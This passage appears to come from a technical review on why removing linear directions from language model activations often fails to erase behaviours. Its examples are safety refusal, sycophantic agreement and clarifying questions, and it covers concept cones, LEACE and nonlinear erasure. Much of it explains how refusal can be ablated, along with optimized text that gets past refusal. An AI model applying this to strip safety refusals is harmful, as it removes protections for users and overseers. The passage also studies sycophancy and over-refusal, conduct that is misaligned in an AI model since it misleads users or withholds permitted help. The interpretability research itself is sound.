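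Buchan computed a direction from the model's activations before it agreed and before it disagreed, then added it to push the model toward disagreeing. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%. The direction represented agreement in general, though testing only those topics would have suggested that it was specific to sycophancy. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell. It fell by 14% on true statements that the model had initially accepted about as often as the sycophantic ones. With a neutral prompt instead of one asking the model to talk like a friend, agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%, even at a lower steering strength.

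A better contrast might have avoided this. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used questions whose answers the model knew to compute separate directions for agreeing with users who are right and agreeing with users who are wrong. The two directions were nearly identical in early layers of Qwen3-30B, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine was about 0.07, and adding either direction mainly changed the behavior it was computed for. Buchan's direction came from an early layer, but the same problem appeared at a middle layer, so changing the layer alone was not enough.

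Both experiments used steering rather than ablation. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' main test, the unedited model almost never agreed with false claims, so steering could only increase sycophantic agreement. The researchers showed that a model can represent the two kinds of agreement separately, which makes selective removal plausible, but this test did not remove sycophancy.

The choice of token matters for a similar reason. Activations from a finished answer partly reflect what the model has already written, which may not be what caused the model to write it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) took steering vectors averaged over answers and removed the part that matched a direction from the boundary between prompt and answer. The remaining vectors steered the models much less reliably. The examples used to find a direction can also be too narrow. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large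 Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that directions from single types of refusal transferred poorly, while one from a mixture of types worked broadly.

### What better method would and would not repair

Someone can always suggest another error that might explain a failed ablation, so the view is testable only when it predicts which edits will fail and which corrections will help. *Centered Ablation* recorded such predictions for five models before each model generated any text. Four of the five were right. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, where the correction preserved harmless answers but, contrary to the prediction, did not make refusal removal more effective.

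Some of the earlier failures look fixable. In Srivastav's language experiments, removing the whole difference in means at every layer might well work better than the narrower edits did, though this has not been shown.

Other failures persisted despite at least one correction. After the overlap correction, Gemma-2-9B no longer opened with a refusal, but in 116 of 240 replies it explained why the request was harmful instead of complying. The researchers found a second direction that separated these deflections from compliance. Ablating it alone had no effect, and switching between the two directions as needed worked no better than using the first alone.

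This could be evidence of a second mechanism, but the edit covered only the last layer. It changed the choice of each word but not the earlier layers' activations, which the model uses again when writing later words. Joad and colleagues ablated their mixed direction at every layer of the same model and turned 81% of its refusals into replies that a classifier did not count as refusals. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that editing more layers could remove at least some of the deflections.

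Emotional tone was harder to remove. At three times the normal strength, the corrected edit removed 60% of the words associated with an emotion, but the share of replies in which a judge still recognized that emotion fell by only 19 percentage points. The same edit also substantially reworded more than half of the answers to unrelated prompts. A passage can be sad throughout without using the word "sad", so changing word choice at the last layer may miss most of what conveys the tone. Here too, a wider edit might do better.

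Llama's clarifying questions are a stronger challenge to this view, because some survived even though Jalal-Kamali ablated the direction at every layer. The edit was probably not too narrow, but the estimate of the direction may have been imprecise, and the edit set the component to zero rather than to its average on prompts that Llama answered directly. Using that average should remove most of the remaining questions if zero was the wrong value, and computing the direction from more prompts should remove more of them if the estimate was imprecise. If neither change helped, the case for a second source of the behavior would be much stronger.

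The duplication direction is the hardest case to blame on technique. Projection can strengthen a behavior if it uses the wrong reference point, but no choice of reference point explains why the model's error grew steadily as Dahiya and Blondin subtracted more of the direction. The remaining explanation is that they had the wrong direction. That may be correct, but it would mean that a direction can track the relevant information without causing the error.

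## The view that the behavior occupies several directions

Ablating one direction can also fail because the model represents the behavior along more than one. Suppose a model refuses two types of request, and consider just two coordinates of its activations. Requests of type A give (4, 0), requests of type B give (0, 4), and harmless requests give (0, 0). With equal numbers of A and B, the average over refused requests is (2, 2), so the difference-in-means direction points along (1, 1). Projecting out that direction turns (4, 0) into (2, −2) and (0, 4) into (−2, 2).

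Whether the model still refuses depends on how later layers use these values. If they add the two coordinates, they get zero for both types, as they would for a harmless request, and refusal stops. If they trigger a refusal whenever either coordinate exceeds 1, both types still trigger it, because ablation halves the signal but leaves each type with a coordinate of 2.

Repeating the recipe wouldn't reveal the problem, because the refused requests now have the same mean as the harmless ones, (0, 0). For the recipe to work, a researcher would first have to separate the types. Type A alone now differs from harmless requests by (2, −2), and removing that direction too brings every activation to (0, 0). Another option is iterative nullspace projection, which fits a new classifier after each removal to look for what remains.

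The direction also depends on the mix of examples. If nine in ten refused requests were type A, the average would be (3.6, 0.4), and the direction would lie almost along the first coordinate. Removing it would take type A to about (0.05, −0.44) but leave type B nearly intact at (−0.44, 3.95), so the edit would appear to work on most prompts and fail on the rest.

### Concept cones

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They started from a random direction and adjusted it, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They optimized for directions that caused refusal when added and that, when ablated, stopped refusal with little effect on answers to harmless requests. The resulting directions suppressed refusal about as well as difference-in-means directions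 and had fewer side effects. The loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA was 40% smaller on average.

The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N and contains every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no weight λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. Negative weights are excluded because moving backwards along a refusal direction would weaken refusal. The search tested random mixtures as well as the starting directions, so that the whole region would control refusal and not just its edges.

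Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, the least effective directions in the cone became even less effective, especially in small models. They suggest that larger models have room for more distinct refusal directions because their activations have more coordinates (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version). *From Directions to Cones* (2025) extends the method to how models judge whether statements are true. It also finds cones, but the meaning of the individual directions that span them is still unclear.

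A cone shows that the refusal direction is not unique. It doesn't explain why ablating one direction would fail, because the search selects directions that each suppress refusal on their own. It also doesn't show that later layers use more than one direction. Suppose harmful requests give (4, 4), and the model refuses when the coordinates add up to more than 5. Removing either coordinate leaves a total of 4, and removing any positive combination of the two directions leaves less than 4. Ablating any of these directions therefore stops refusal, and adding enough of any of them to (0, 0) causes it. This model has a two-dimensional cone, but its decision depends only on the sum of the coordinates, which varies along a single direction.

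The same toy model predicts that larger cones contain weaker directions. With five coordinates of 4 each, the total is 20, and removing one leaves 16, which stops refusal only if the threshold is at least 16. The deterioration that Wollschläger and colleagues observed could therefore come from a single readout that overlaps with many directions, or from a model with limited room for separate ones.

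### When perpendicular directions are independent

Directions that act separately would be better evidence for several mechanisms, but perpendicular directions may not do so. If r·v = 0, projecting out v leaves the component along r unchanged at that point, but later layers compute their outputs from the edited activations and may write less along r as a result. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

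They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Let x be the activation at some layer in the unedited model, and let x₍μ₎ be the activation at the same layer when direction μ has been ablated throughout. Directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x₍μ₎, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x₍λ₎, μ)

Ablating one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other, either directly or through later layers.

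After adding a penalty for breaking this rule, the researchers still found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each was less effective than the one before, but all were much more effective than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together suppressed more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement, so the improvement did not come just from removing more directions.

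Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. The additive effect is good evidence that the directions carry different information, but they could still feed into one later decision. In the five-coordinate example, removing each further coordinate also lowers the total, although the model uses only the sum. The researchers acknowledge that they optimized every direction toward the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They used the difference-in-means direction to generate the targets for harmful requests and for induced refusals.

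An optimizer might also find directions that the model never uses on real text. To check this, the researchers optimized text to weaken one of the independent directions when added to a harmful request. The text weakened the direction and got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. Input text can therefore affect the direction, although text optimized to do so is not typical input.

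### Different reasons for refusing

In the opening example, each of the two directions belongs to a different type of request. Joad and colleagues looked for this pattern by sorting prompts from four datasets into 11 categories. Some prompts were harmful, such as requests for hate speech or help with crimes. Others asked for things a model can't do, treated the model as if it were human, or were too vague to answer. One category contained harmless requests that sound harmful. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each category in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

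In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between the directions for different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for crime and hate speech were close, with a cosine of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound harmful were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Estimation error can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95. Subject matter alone can't explain them either, since every category covered many topics.

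If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, projecting out one leaves √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of the other's length. Ablating one category's direction should therefore have little effect on refusals in other categories. Joad and colleagues tested this on a shared pool of prompts from all 11 categories, counting how many refusals became replies that a classifier did not label as refusals.

| Direction ablated | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
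|---|---|---|---|
| From a single category (lowest to highest) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| "Mixed-source" direction in the main results | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Mixed directions in the appendix, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |

The last two rows should describe the same kind of direction. According to the main text, the mixed-source direction came from prompts sampled evenly across the 11 categories. The appendix reports five directions of that kind for each model, and the best reached only 63.8%, 41.0% and 73.6%. The higher figures match other entries. The 87.1% for Qwen belongs to a direction computed from a single dataset, while the figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of five directions from a more selective sample of the categories. Directions from that sample averaged 65.5% in Llama and 78.9% in Gemma, so choosing the best made little difference there,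 but they averaged only 51.4% in Qwen. The appendix does not explain the discrepancy.

A second discrepancy concerns safety. Joad and colleagues say that ablating the "safety-derived" direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, while roughly 30 to 50% of refusals in most non-safety categories remained. On the shared pool, however, the direction for the general safety category removed only 1.8 to 14.1% of refusals. The first result may come from the single-dataset direction instead, though the paper doesn't settle this. In Gemma, that direction produced a similar pattern, removing 95.7% of refusals in the safety and content-policy categories and 25.0% of the others.

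Even if the main figures are accurate, the result also supports the one-direction view. The categories have different directions, but these overlap enough that removing one well-chosen direction, such as the mixed one, suppresses most refusals. In the opening example, the direction (1, 1) comes from a mixture of both types of refusal, and removing it halves the signal for each. If later layers produce a refusal only when more than half the signal remains, this one ablation stops both types.

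The weakness of the single-category directions is also poor evidence that each category has its own direction. Gemma's test pool contained 227 prompts from across the categories, but the general safety direction changed only about four refusals and the professional advice direction changed none, so both evidently failed on their own categories too. The single-dataset direction came from the same dataset as the general safety direction and used the same number of prompts, but it removed 75.8% of Gemma's refusals, while the general safety direction removed 1.8%. The choice of prompts within a dataset can evidently matter more than the number of categories they cover, as we would expect if better technique were enough.

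The refusals that remained after removing the best directions are more suggestive of several directions. In Gemma, removing the best mixed direction eliminated 96.9% of refusals in the safety and content-policy categories but only 40.6% of the others. A second direction for refusing vague or impossible requests would explain this gap. But the model may have no good alternative to some of these refusals. A text-only model can't transcribe a recording, and it might have to invent an answer to an incomplete question. The classifier also sometimes counted requests for clarification as refusals, on replies where human annotators disagreed.

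Adding the directions gave much more uniform results than removing them. At high strength, each of the 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and almost as many harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the reasons Gemma gave. With the direction from requests that treat the model as human, Gemma cited its limitations as an AI in every sampled refusal. With the general safety direction, it always cited harm or ethics. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into sparse, often interpretable parts. They found that the categories shared a large core of parts, with more specialized ones for particular styles and subjects. Some of the difference between refusal directions may therefore be in what the model says when it refuses rather than whether it refuses.

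### How many directions it takes

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* proposes a way to count the directions needed to control a behavior. The researchers extract the k most important directions from a set of contrasting examples, then test both adding them and ablating them. A reply counts as a success only if the behavior changes as intended and the text stays coherent. Let S(k) be the success rate. The behavior's steering dimensionality is t if, for both operations,

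S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) when k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) when k ≥ t

Control should improve as the number of directions increases to t, then level off. It must also be reliable at t directions, because a method that never works would level off immediately.

The researchers tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal that came from safety training was one-dimensional in both models, since a single direction suppressed it and more directions added little. Several ways of extracting the direction worked about equally well, which agrees with the finding that the refusal direction is not unique.

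The result was different when a system prompt told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions. The researchers call this "refusal in general contexts" and computed directions for it by comparing refusals with helpful answers to the same harmless questions. Even five dimensions did not give reliable control. In Llama, adding directions stopped helping after about three, and ablation was ineffective in every setting tested. In Qwen, ablation did change refusals, but at three and five dimensions it also made the replies less coherent, which lowered the success rate. The directions for safety-trained refusal did little to suppress instructed refusal.

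Removing instructed refusal may therefore require ablating more than five directions, or the five may have been poorly chosen, and the experiment can't show which. The activations used to find them came from the end of completed replies rather than the boundary between prompt and answer. By default, the ablation covered only the middle third of the layers, whereas Che and Li substantially reduced instructed refusals in another model by ablating a single direction at every layer and position. The instruction also remains in the prompt, so later layers can draw on it again through attention.

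The number of dimensions along which activations vary can differ from the number needed to control a behavior. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) measures how many principal components account for 80% of the variation in a model's activations. Refusals of harmless requests needed substantially more components than refusals of harmful ones, which suggests to the researchers that ablating a few directions may miss part of over-refusal. But activations also vary with topic, length and wording, and much of that variation may be unrelated to the decision to refuse.

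Removing more directions doesn't always help. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) computes separate directions for different kinds of harmful content and ablates the whole subspace they span, to make models produce less harmful text under attack. This helped only slightly, about as much as ablating the subspace's dominant direction. Steering along that one direction worked much better, and strong enough steering eliminated harmful replies but made the models slightly less useful. The researchers suspect some aspects of harmfulness lay outside the subspace. Another possibility is that the directions represent harmful content without being what causes the model to produce it.

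Informal replications posted to an online forum give some support to the multi-direction view. In one, removing a single direction worked well in several small models but poorly in Llama-3.2-1B and 3B. A language model scored how far the replies complied, from 0 to 1. In the 1B model, the score was 0.25 after removing one direction, 0.37 after three and 0.30 after five. In the 3B model, it rose from 0.26 to 0.34 and then 0.37. The extra directions came from other layers, so the gain may mean that the refusal direction changes with depth, not that one layer uses several. The 3B result also has a rival explanation, since *Centered Ablation* found that correcting for overlap with the direction all activations share made a single-direction edit much more effective.

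Another forum experiment covered Qwen 3 models, which can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Removing one direction was not enough in the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions, but removing several together reduced refusal. A later paper by the same researcher, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026), introduced a faster way to find such subspaces, which also performed better on ablation than the alternatives tested. Winninger cautions that it is still unclear how the subspaces found by different methods relate to each other. If each method finds a different subspace and all of them work to some extent, the number of dimensions may depend as much on the method as on the model.

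Removing a property completely can take far more than five directions. One task in *Refit the Probe* (2026) is parity, or whether a count is odd or even. In Pythia-160M, a probe read parity with 98% accuracy before any directions were removed. Reducing that to 54% took an average of 140 directions, and some runs reached the limit of 256. Performance on the task fell by 71%, compared with 2% after removing 256 random directions, so the erased subspace mattered to the task. On a bracket-matching task, however, removing 256 random directions from the same model, a third of the layer's 768 dimensions, lowered performance by 42%. A large subspace ablation therefore needs a random control of the same size, because removing that many dimensions can stop a behavior just by damaging the model.

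### Several inputs to one decision

The two views may both be right at different points in the network. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what changes inside Llama 3.1 8B when further training teaches it to refuse disguised harmful requests, such as those presented as fiction or role-play. They fitted a linear map from the model's activations before training to its activations after training, and found the main directions along which training had moved them.

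One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse and responded mainly to harmful subjects. Smaller directions, perpendicular to it, responded to the ways prompts disguised harmful requests. One was associated with hypothetical framing, another with role-play, and a third with prompts that combined an imaginary scenario with a demand for a cheerful opening. Suppressing the third direction removed the model's new ability to refuse that style of prompt but didn't affect its refusals of other styles. Suppressing the dominant direction in a later layer removed all the newly trained refusals.

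Pan and colleagues then suppressed most of the smaller directions and left the dominant one alone. Refusal still fell, because the smaller directions influence how strongly later layers express the dominant one. A direction associated with hypothetical framing weakened the dominant direction, while one associated with references to ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts, strengthened it. In this model, refusal depends on several directions in the middle layers and on something close to one direction in later layers.

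This arrangement would explain why one well-placed ablation can suppress every kind of refusal, while ablating a direction from an earlier layer or a narrower set of prompts affects only some. Similarly, in forum experiments on steering models to write code, different vectors that produced code when added at one layer led to nearly parallel activations eight layers later. Perpendicular directions can thus have the same effect because later layers turn them into the same signal.

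Pan and colleagues' method provides limited evidence about refusal in general because it captures only what the extra training changed. It would miss any feature the model already had, such as an ability to recognize toxic content. They also subtracted directions with a chosen strength, which can push activations past the neutral point. Even so, the selective loss of one kind of refusal is hard to explain if every refusal depends on the same single direction throughout the network.

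### One label for several behaviors

Sometimes a single name covers several behaviors. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed separate directions for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true claims, and praising the user, which is another form of sycophancy. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both agreement directions throughout the network, with cosines below 0.2.

In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviors changed by 1.0 point. Praise was less cleanly separated from the other behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering changed praise by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9.

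The researchers also built a small subspace for each behavior from nine datasets and projected it out. In later layers, their linear score could no longer detect that behavior but could still detect the other two. In early layers, removing the subspace for genuine agreement also made false agreement harder to detect, since the model had not yet separated them. This test measured only whether the behavior could be detected in the activations, so it doesn't show that ablation would have stopped the model from producing it. In a separate test, steering remained selective after the researchers removed the other behaviors' subspaces.

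A direction for "sycophancy" as a whole can still work, because a difference in means overlaps with the direction for each behavior in its examples. But removing it may reduce flattery and leave false agreement, or reduce honest agreement as well. A single "sycophancy" score would make this look like partial removal of one behavior.

The same might be true of Llama's surviving clarifying questions. The "derail" label is broad and could cover several habits with different directions. If so, computing a separate direction for each type of reply and ablating them together should remove more of the behavior than ablating the single direction did. However, Jalal-Kamali had few derailed replies to divide by type.

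### Why refusal may be unusually concentrated

The number of directions may depend on how developers train the behavior. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, examined this in an OLMo 2 model with about 1 billion parameters. Models often learn to refuse from examples that begin in nearly the same way, such as with an apology. Labunets traced the refusal direction to the changes in activations produced by training on the first word or word fragment of those refusals. Repetitive openings were associated with training updates concentrated in a few directions and with refusals that were easier to remove.

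Labunets measured this concentration using stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions. If they are 3, 1 and 1, the stable rank is (9 + 1 + 1)/9, or about 1.2, while three equal values give 3. In controlled fine-tuning experiments, more varied refusal openings could raise the stable rank and make refusal harder to remove by ablation.

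This case study covers only one small model, but it suggests why safety-trained refusal so often looks one-dimensional. It also suggests that findings about refusal may not apply to other behaviors. Unlike refusal, sycophancy and clarifying questions have no stock opening, so training may spread them over more directions from the start.

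## The view that the behavior is encoded nonlinearly

Removing more directions helps only if researchers can find the right ones, and the usual ways of finding them are linear. A model might store part of the information behind a behavior in a form that no linear classifier can detect. Difference-in-means directions and linear probes would then miss that part, but the model's nonlinear layers could still use it. This is mathematically possible, but there is much less evidence that it has caused any particular ablation to fail.

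### What the LEACE theorem guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, the method that Marshall and colleagues tried on refusal, and proves the theorem behind it. The theorem applies when each activation x has one of two labels, such as 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. If the average activation is the same for both labels, no predictor of the form wᵀx + b achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train classifiers.

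The proof is short. For a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least as large as the loss at the group's average prediction (Jensen's inequality). Because the predictor is linear apart from the constant b, a group's average prediction is the prediction at its average activation. If both groups have the average μ, then

E[L(wᵀx + b, z)] ≥ E[L(wᵀμ + b, z)]

The prediction on the right, wᵀμ + b, is the same for every input, so the predictor does no better than a constant. Conversely, if no linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss, the averages must be equal.

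For a two-valued concept, the averages μ₁ and μ₀ differ only along r, so projecting out r makes them equal, as in the first worked example. LEACE also makes them equal, and of all the affine edits that do so, it changes the activations least on average.

A linear probe can still succeed unless the gap closes completely. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tests a softer filter that shrinks some components without deleting them. Across three models and seven targets, newly trained linear probes were 89.3% accurate both before and after the filter, because a probe can compensate for a smaller signal with larger weights.

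### Other inputs and later layers

The guarantee covers only the activations used to compute the averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it may not hold for unseen data, where the averages may differ. It can also fail within a subset of the original data. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a collection of biographies from which a linear classifier cannot predict gender overall, but can predict it among nurses alone. This could happen if gender shifted the activations one way for nurses and the opposite way for another profession, so that the shifts canceled out in the full collection.

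The guarantee also applies to only one layer at a time, and later layers can restore what an edit removes. *LEACE* therefore fits its edits in sequence, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. It erases the concept at the first layer, runs the edited activations through the next layer, fits a new edit to the result, and repeats this through the last layer. Fitting every edit on the unmodified model and applying them all at once may not work, because each edit changes what later layers receive.

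Researchers usually apply directional ablation with even less care than this. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment on Llama's clarifying questions, for example, the direction was computed at layer 40 from half of the prompts. Removing it did not guarantee equal averages at other layers, on the other half of the prompts, or even at layer 40 once the earlier layers had changed. Linear information probably survived the edit, so the clarifying questions Llama still asked are not evidence of nonlinear encoding.

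Scrubbing shows how much models can depend on linear information. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. But some of the increase may come from side effects. In Pythia 6.9B, the same procedure raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57. A predictor that used only word frequencies could achieve 2.66, and losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than such a predictor.

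### Four points that no direction separates

A linear method can miss a behavior that is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose inputs that show the behavior give activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and inputs that don't give (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all four equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and gives no direction to delete.

No line separates the groups either. A classifier w₁x + w₂y + b would have to be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and adding those two conditions gives 2b > 0. It would also have to be negative at the other two points, which gives 2b < 0. A line can get at most three of the four points right, for example by testing whether x + y is greater than 1. A probe can therefore score above 50% even when the averages are equal, which is consistent with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss.

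The product xy separates the groups perfectly, since it is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. An MLP inside a transformer could do the same with two units, by computing

|x + y| = max(0, x + y) + max(0, −x − y)

This value is 2 for the first group and 0 for the second. If the MLP writes the result to the residual stream, the concept has an ordinary direction in later layers.

This could make an ablation fail. Suppose there is a third coordinate that is 2 when the behavior occurs and 0 otherwise. The difference in means is now (0, 0, 2), so ablation deletes the third coordinate and leaves the original four points. The behavior stops if later layers use only that coordinate, but it can survive if they also compute |x + y|.

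Something close to this pattern occurs in real models. Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest in *The Geometry of Truth* that some layers of LLaMA-2 models represent how closely two things are associated rather than whether the statement about them is true. Let the first coordinate be 1 for a close association and −1 for a weak one, and the second be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The true statements "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in Canada" are then (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The false statements "Beijing is not in China" and "Beijing is in Canada" are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

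In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction, and their negated versions separated in the opposite direction. In later layers the two directions aligned. True and false statements that one number is larger than another also separated in the opposite direction from statements that one number is smaller than another, but in the 70-billion-parameter version both kinds separated in the same direction. These observations come from the directions of greatest variation, so a weaker direction for truth may have existed in earlier layers. Still, they suggest that a concept can require a nonlinear method to read it at one layer and have its own direction at a later layer, where difference in means could find it.

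Subspace ablation can also remove a nonlinear code. Deleting only the direction (1, 1) from the four points isn't enough, because |x − y| is still 0 for the first group and 2 for the second. Deleting both coordinates makes all four points identical, so the groups can no longer be told apart. It is hard to know which plane to delete, though, when the difference in means is zero.

### Removing one classifier after another

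One way to search for further directions is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out*. It trains a linear classifier to predict the label, then projects the direction defined by the classifier's weights out of every activation. The classifier now gives the same output for all of them. The method then trains a new classifier on the projected activations and projects out its direction too, repeating this until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

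Removing the first classifier's direction is rarely enough, because a classifier doesn't need to use all the available information. Suppose the averages of two groups differ by (2, 1), but the second coordinate is so noisy that the classifier relies almost entirely on the first. Deleting the first coordinate leaves the averages 1 apart along the second, and a new classifier can use that difference. Projecting out the difference in means, (2, 1)/√5, would have made the averages equal in one step. Removing a direction taken from a probe's weights can therefore leave linear information behind even when the probe is accurate.

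The researchers tested the method on word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for single words, by trying to remove the distinction between words with male and female associations. Over 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered the distinction with 85.0% accuracy.

Iterative projection can also delete far more than it needs to. *LEACE* compares the two approaches on BERT, an older language model, using 18 parts of speech. After twenty rounds of iterative projection had removed 360 dimensions, a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions. More rounds wouldn't help with the four points either, because the first classifier would find no direction to remove and the procedure would stop.

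### Trying to erase nonlinear information

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to extend erasure to nonlinear classifiers. A kernel compares two vectors as if each had extra coordinates computed from the original ones. For example, adding the product xy as a coordinate to the four points would let a linear method find the difference between the groups and remove it. They erased gender from word embeddings in such expanded spaces, then trained a network to convert the results back into ordinary vectors.

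Before the edit, every type of classifier the researchers tested identified gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, a classifier using the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But a network with one hidden layer still identified gender with 97% accuracy, whichever kernel the eraser used. With a polynomial kernel, changing only the classifier's settings raised its accuracy from 59% to 98%.

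Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, got much closer to complete removal by matching the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages. No classifier can tell apart two groups with identical distributions. Their method searches for a linear projection that makes the distributions as similar as possible, and its strongest version removes the linear information first. The table shows how well nonlinear classifiers recovered the concept and how well they performed another task on the same vectors.

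| Data and concept removed | Dimensions kept | Concept accuracy before and after | Chance | Other task before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, gender | 125 | 100.0% → 51.8% | 50.0% | Not applicable |
| Biographies, gender | 50 | 99.4% → 54.1% | 53.5% | Occupation: 80.0% → 54.1% |
| Biographies, gender | 150 | 99.4% → 55.9% | 53.5% | Occupation: 80.0% → 65.5% |
| Tweets, dialect | 15 | 88.0% → 57.2% | 50.0% | Sentiment: 75.8% → 70.2% |

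The BERT biography vectors had 768 dimensions, so the edit in the second row deleted more than nine tenths of them. A linear projection can thus remove nonlinear information, but one this large also removes much useful information. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since gender and occupation are correlated in the biographies.

Near-chance accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports an experiment in which neural-network classifiers performed at chance on erased vectors while a kernel classifier reached about 80% accuracy. After the researchers transformed the vectors further, the networks did about as well as the kernel classifier. The concept had still been in the erased vectors, but in a form that the networks had trouble learning from.

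No general method yet exists for removing nonlinearly encoded concepts. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) finds that earlier nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees of complete removal, and proposes one whose guarantee depends on making the edited representation statistically independent of the concept. *LEACE* conjectures that preventing every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept, without destroying other information, is intractable unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could encode a concept in effectively encrypted form.

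### Features that need more than one dimension

A single direction can't capture some concepts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. The paper calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together.

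For an idealized circle, number the days from 0 to 6 and place day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

If Monday is day 0, it sits at (1, 0), and the other six days average (−1/6, 0). The difference-in-means direction for "Monday" is therefore the horizontal axis. Deleting it leaves Monday at a height of 0 and the other days at about ±0.43, ±0.78 and ±0.97. The other six heights also average 0, so the theorem applies and no linear predictor of "Monday" beats a constant guess. A nonlinear predictor could still identify Monday by checking whether the height is close to 0.

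Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation for the named day to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the models' preferred answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. This is good evidence that the circle is sufficient to represent the day, but it doesn't show that the circle is necessary, because the experiment did not remove the circle while leaving the rest of the activation intact.

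The researchers stress that these circles are linear in one sense, because each lies within a low-dimensional subspace, so deleting the whole plane would remove the circle. Experiments on other curved features support this approach. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a model tracks the number of characters in a line of text to decide where to break it. The count follows a curve, and deleting the linear subspace around that curve at one early layer substantially worsened the model's predictions of line breaks but had little effect on other predictions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports a weaker effect for arithmetic. Deleting the subspace holding curved number features lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for the full subspace that a linear probe used.

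For these features, the remedy is much the same as it would be if the behavior occupied several directions, which is to find the right subspace and delete all of it. The best examples involve things with a natural order, such as dates, counts and quantities. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds strong curvature in how models represent uncertain estimates, but only in numerical settings. These examples don't show whether refusal, sycophancy or a harmful trait has a comparable shape.

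### Whether the hidden information drives the behavior

A classifier that recovers a concept shows that the information is available, not that the model uses it. A flexible classifier is especially weak evidence, because it may perform computations that the model never does. Engels and colleagues also found circular representations of days and months in GPT-2, but GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, about as many as random guessing.

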